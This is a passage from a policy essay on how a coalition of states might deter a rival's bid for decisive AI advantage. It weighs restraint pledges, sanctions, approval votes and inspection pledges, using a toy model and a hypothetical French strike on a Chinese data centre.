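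The legal comparison has a different weakness. Courts make binding rulings on what "reasonable" means, but a coalition has no such court unless it creates one, so a hawkish member could decide for itself that the rival had crossed a vague line. A coalition that wants to keep some ambiguity should therefore be vague about its response, as Washington is over Taiwan, but as clear as it can about the trigger.

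### Restraint instead of threats

Some researchers would prefer that states not threaten force at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so a threat to strike them isn't credible. Each would also watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war. He proposes that both formally promise not to attack the other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make its society and infrastructure harder to damage.

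He expects advanced AI to arrive through many uneven steps, none of which would give one country total control. That would keep G low. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that AI may already have begun to speed up its own development. A promise not to attack would be under the most strain if that process suddenly accelerated.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, also favours making attacks less attractive, by spreading data centres out, protecting them and building spares. The danger is greatest, according to the study as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the first country's lead to last. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing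 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to slow AI progress.

Protecting data centres would make an early strike less tempting to a hawkish partner. It would also make it harder for the coalition to stop a real bid, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid it. A coalition can't fully achieve both restraint of its partners and the ability to stop a bid. It should prefer protection if it thinks real bids are rare and hawks are common, but it has reason to keep the sites vulnerable if it thinks a successful bid would be catastrophic and irreversible.

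A promise of restraint also has to hold when a country would gain by breaking it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a game. Both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable. Including dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of the AI, makes cooperation more attractive.

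Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how a leading AI power could convince others that it would not use its lead to destroy them. It could make public promises, but even an aggressive government would have to expect to lose more by breaking them than it would gain from dominance. Governments also change, and a president who sincerely promised restraint might think differently once nobody could resist. Patell and Guest accept that reassurance is very hard if everyone is certain that one country will dominate. They are more hopeful if other states doubt that dominance is possible, or expect it to be temporary, because reassurance then only has to make an attack look like a worse gamble than waiting.

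Reassurance could help a coalition in ways that a firmer threat couldn't. If the rival's promises made a successful bid look less deadly, the hawkish partner would gain less from striking early and B would fall. And if the rival was racing partly because it feared the coalition's AI, similar promises from the coalition would reduce G. Delaney mentions the possibility of writing into an AI model's rules that it must not help overthrow foreign governments.

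### A strike on disputed evidence

Suppose French intelligence concludes that a data centre near the Chinese coast is being used for an AI bid. Germany and Canada see the same evidence and think the site is for a commercial cloud service. France destroys the data centre with missiles from a submarine. Two days later, Chinese missiles hit the French naval base at Brest, and France asks its NATO allies for help.

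France has a good claim under the plain text of Article 5, since Brest is inside the treaty area and the treaty does not exclude provoked attacks. If China had instead shut down French hospitals with a cyberattack, the allies would have had to judge whether the damage amounted to an armed attack. They have said since 2014 that a cyberattack can qualify as one.

Allies that wanted to refuse would turn to the UN Charter. Under Article 1 of the North Atlantic Treaty, members promise to settle disputes peacefully and to refrain from force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. If the French strike was an unlawful attack, China could call its own strike self-defence, and helping France resist lawful self-defence would itself be illegal. France would reply that the AI bid was an imminent threat to its survival, and that China's strike was an illegal reprisal because no French attack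 was under way at the time. No court would settle this before the allies had to act, so each would choose the argument it preferred.

If the allies joined the war on France's side, every hawkish government in the alliance would learn that it could act on evidence its allies had rejected. China would learn that a strike by one member could bring in the rest, which might discourage a real AI bid but might also persuade China to attack several members at once next time.

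If the allies refused all help, hawks would learn to wait for agreement. But Estonia, which has no plans to bomb a data centre and depends on Article 5 against Russia, would also see its allies reading an exception into a treaty that has none. It could reasonably fear that Russia would stage a provocation to exploit that exception. A coalition built only for AI could refuse help with less damage, because its members wouldn't be relying on the same promise for protection against invasion.

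The allies could also defend French territory but take no part in attacks on China. Article 5 allows this, since each member provides what it deems necessary. They might send air defences and repair crews to Brest but refuse to let France use their bases for further strikes. France would learn that its allies would protect its population but would not help it continue its attack. Some moral hazard would remain, because France would lose less than if it were alone. In the toy model, if this protection reduced L from 7 to 4, France would still hold back if it put the chance of the allies joining its attack at 57 per cent or less. This is probably NATO's best option, though it might be hard to sustain if China kept firing.

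The allies also could not easily wait to find out what the data centre had been doing, because the missiles would have destroyed much of the evidence and China would have every reason to say the centre was harmless. A coalition could therefore require a member to share its evidence with the others before acting. A member that struck first and explained later would lose any claim to help beyond the defence of its own territory.

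Covert sabotage would be harder to deal with. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can deter a bid even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But allies need to know who did it to decide whether their partner provoked the retaliation. If France had used malware and denied it, it could have presented itself as an innocent victim, and China might have hit the wrong country.

### Four ways to combine the promises

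A coalition could make its economic penalties certain and leave each member free to decide whether to use force. Suppose the chance of force stays at 0.7, the most that still restrains the partner. A bid is then worth 7.8 to the rival on average, so the penalties must hurt the rival by at least that much. This is more than the 6 it would lose if the coalition intervened, so ordinary sanctions probably wouldn't be enough. If success would let the rival ignore the penalties, they would have to hurt or delay the rival before it succeeds. Scher and colleagues start with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which is sensible because a state without chips is less likely to succeed.

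Responding to the bid with penalties, without promising military support, gives the hawkish partner little encouragement to strike. But if the penalties visibly fail, the partner may decide that only force is left. Penalties can also push the rival into war. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

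Another option is to protect members from retaliation only if the coalition approved their action in advance. This restrains a hawk strongly, much as Washington's veto over Chiang's raids did, because a member that strikes without approval faces retaliation alone. The effect on the rival depends on the voting rule. Suppose five members vote, and each independently recognises a real bid 80 per cent of the time. If three votes are enough, they approve action against 94 per cent of real bids, which is above the 87 per cent needed to deter the rival. The figure falls to 74 per cent if four votes are required and 33 per cent if the vote must be unanimous, so the rival goes ahead in both cases. If each member also wrongly suspects an innocent project 20 per cent of the time, the three-vote rule approves action against about 6 per cent of innocent projects.

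This arrangement could fail because voting takes time and the rival may hear about the vote. A member that trades heavily with the rival may vote no whatever the evidence. A hawk that expects to lose a vote may strike before anyone calls one. Older treaties could also undermine the rule, since a NATO member that struck without approval could still invoke Article 5. To prevent this, allies in the coalition could announce beforehand that they would consider only defensive help necessary after an unapproved strike.

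Members could instead stay ambiguous in public and set private limits on the hawk, as Eisenhower did with Chiang in 1954. With G = 40, no single belief about p restrains both the rival and the partner, so the pledge works only while they keep different beliefs. A leak would end that difference, and a rival making an AI bid would put great effort into spying on the coalition. The rival would then feel safer, or the hawk would if it decided that the public threats were the real policy.

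Private limits on a pledge are safer if publishing them would do no harm. Suppose the members privately tell a hawkish partner that they won't help unless it shares its evidence first. Disclosing that condition wouldn't weaken the threat against a real AI bid, but disclosing that the members don't really intend to fight would ruin it.

The firmest option is a promise to act if inspectors find a bid. A rival that complies can prove it, and one that cheats should expect a response. The hawk also has a good reason to wait, since it would have allies after a finding but not in an early strike. But small gaps in inspection and commitment combine to weaken the threat. If inspectors can reach 95 per cent of sites, detect 95 per cent of the bids there, and the members keep their promise 95 per cent of the time, the rival faces only an 86 per cent chance of intervention, just below the model's threshold.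 Against a nuclear-armed rival, it is very optimistic to assume that members would keep their promise 95 per cent of the time.

Inspectors may also be too slow, or a hawkish partner may not accept their answer. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq while UN inspectors were still asking for more time, and the weapons the two governments expected to find did not exist. A rival can refuse inspections, too. If refusal alone brought military action, the coalition might attack a country that was only protecting commercial or military secrets. A safer rule would impose export controls automatically after a refusal but require a vote before any use of force.

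The inspection pledge is the best of these if the rival has agreed to admit inspectors, because it gives both the rival and the hawk a reason to wait. If the rival has not agreed, the coalition would do better to combine certain export controls with protection only for approved action. This combination would probably not deter a rival convinced it could win everything, but it could slow the bid without promising support to a member that struck first.
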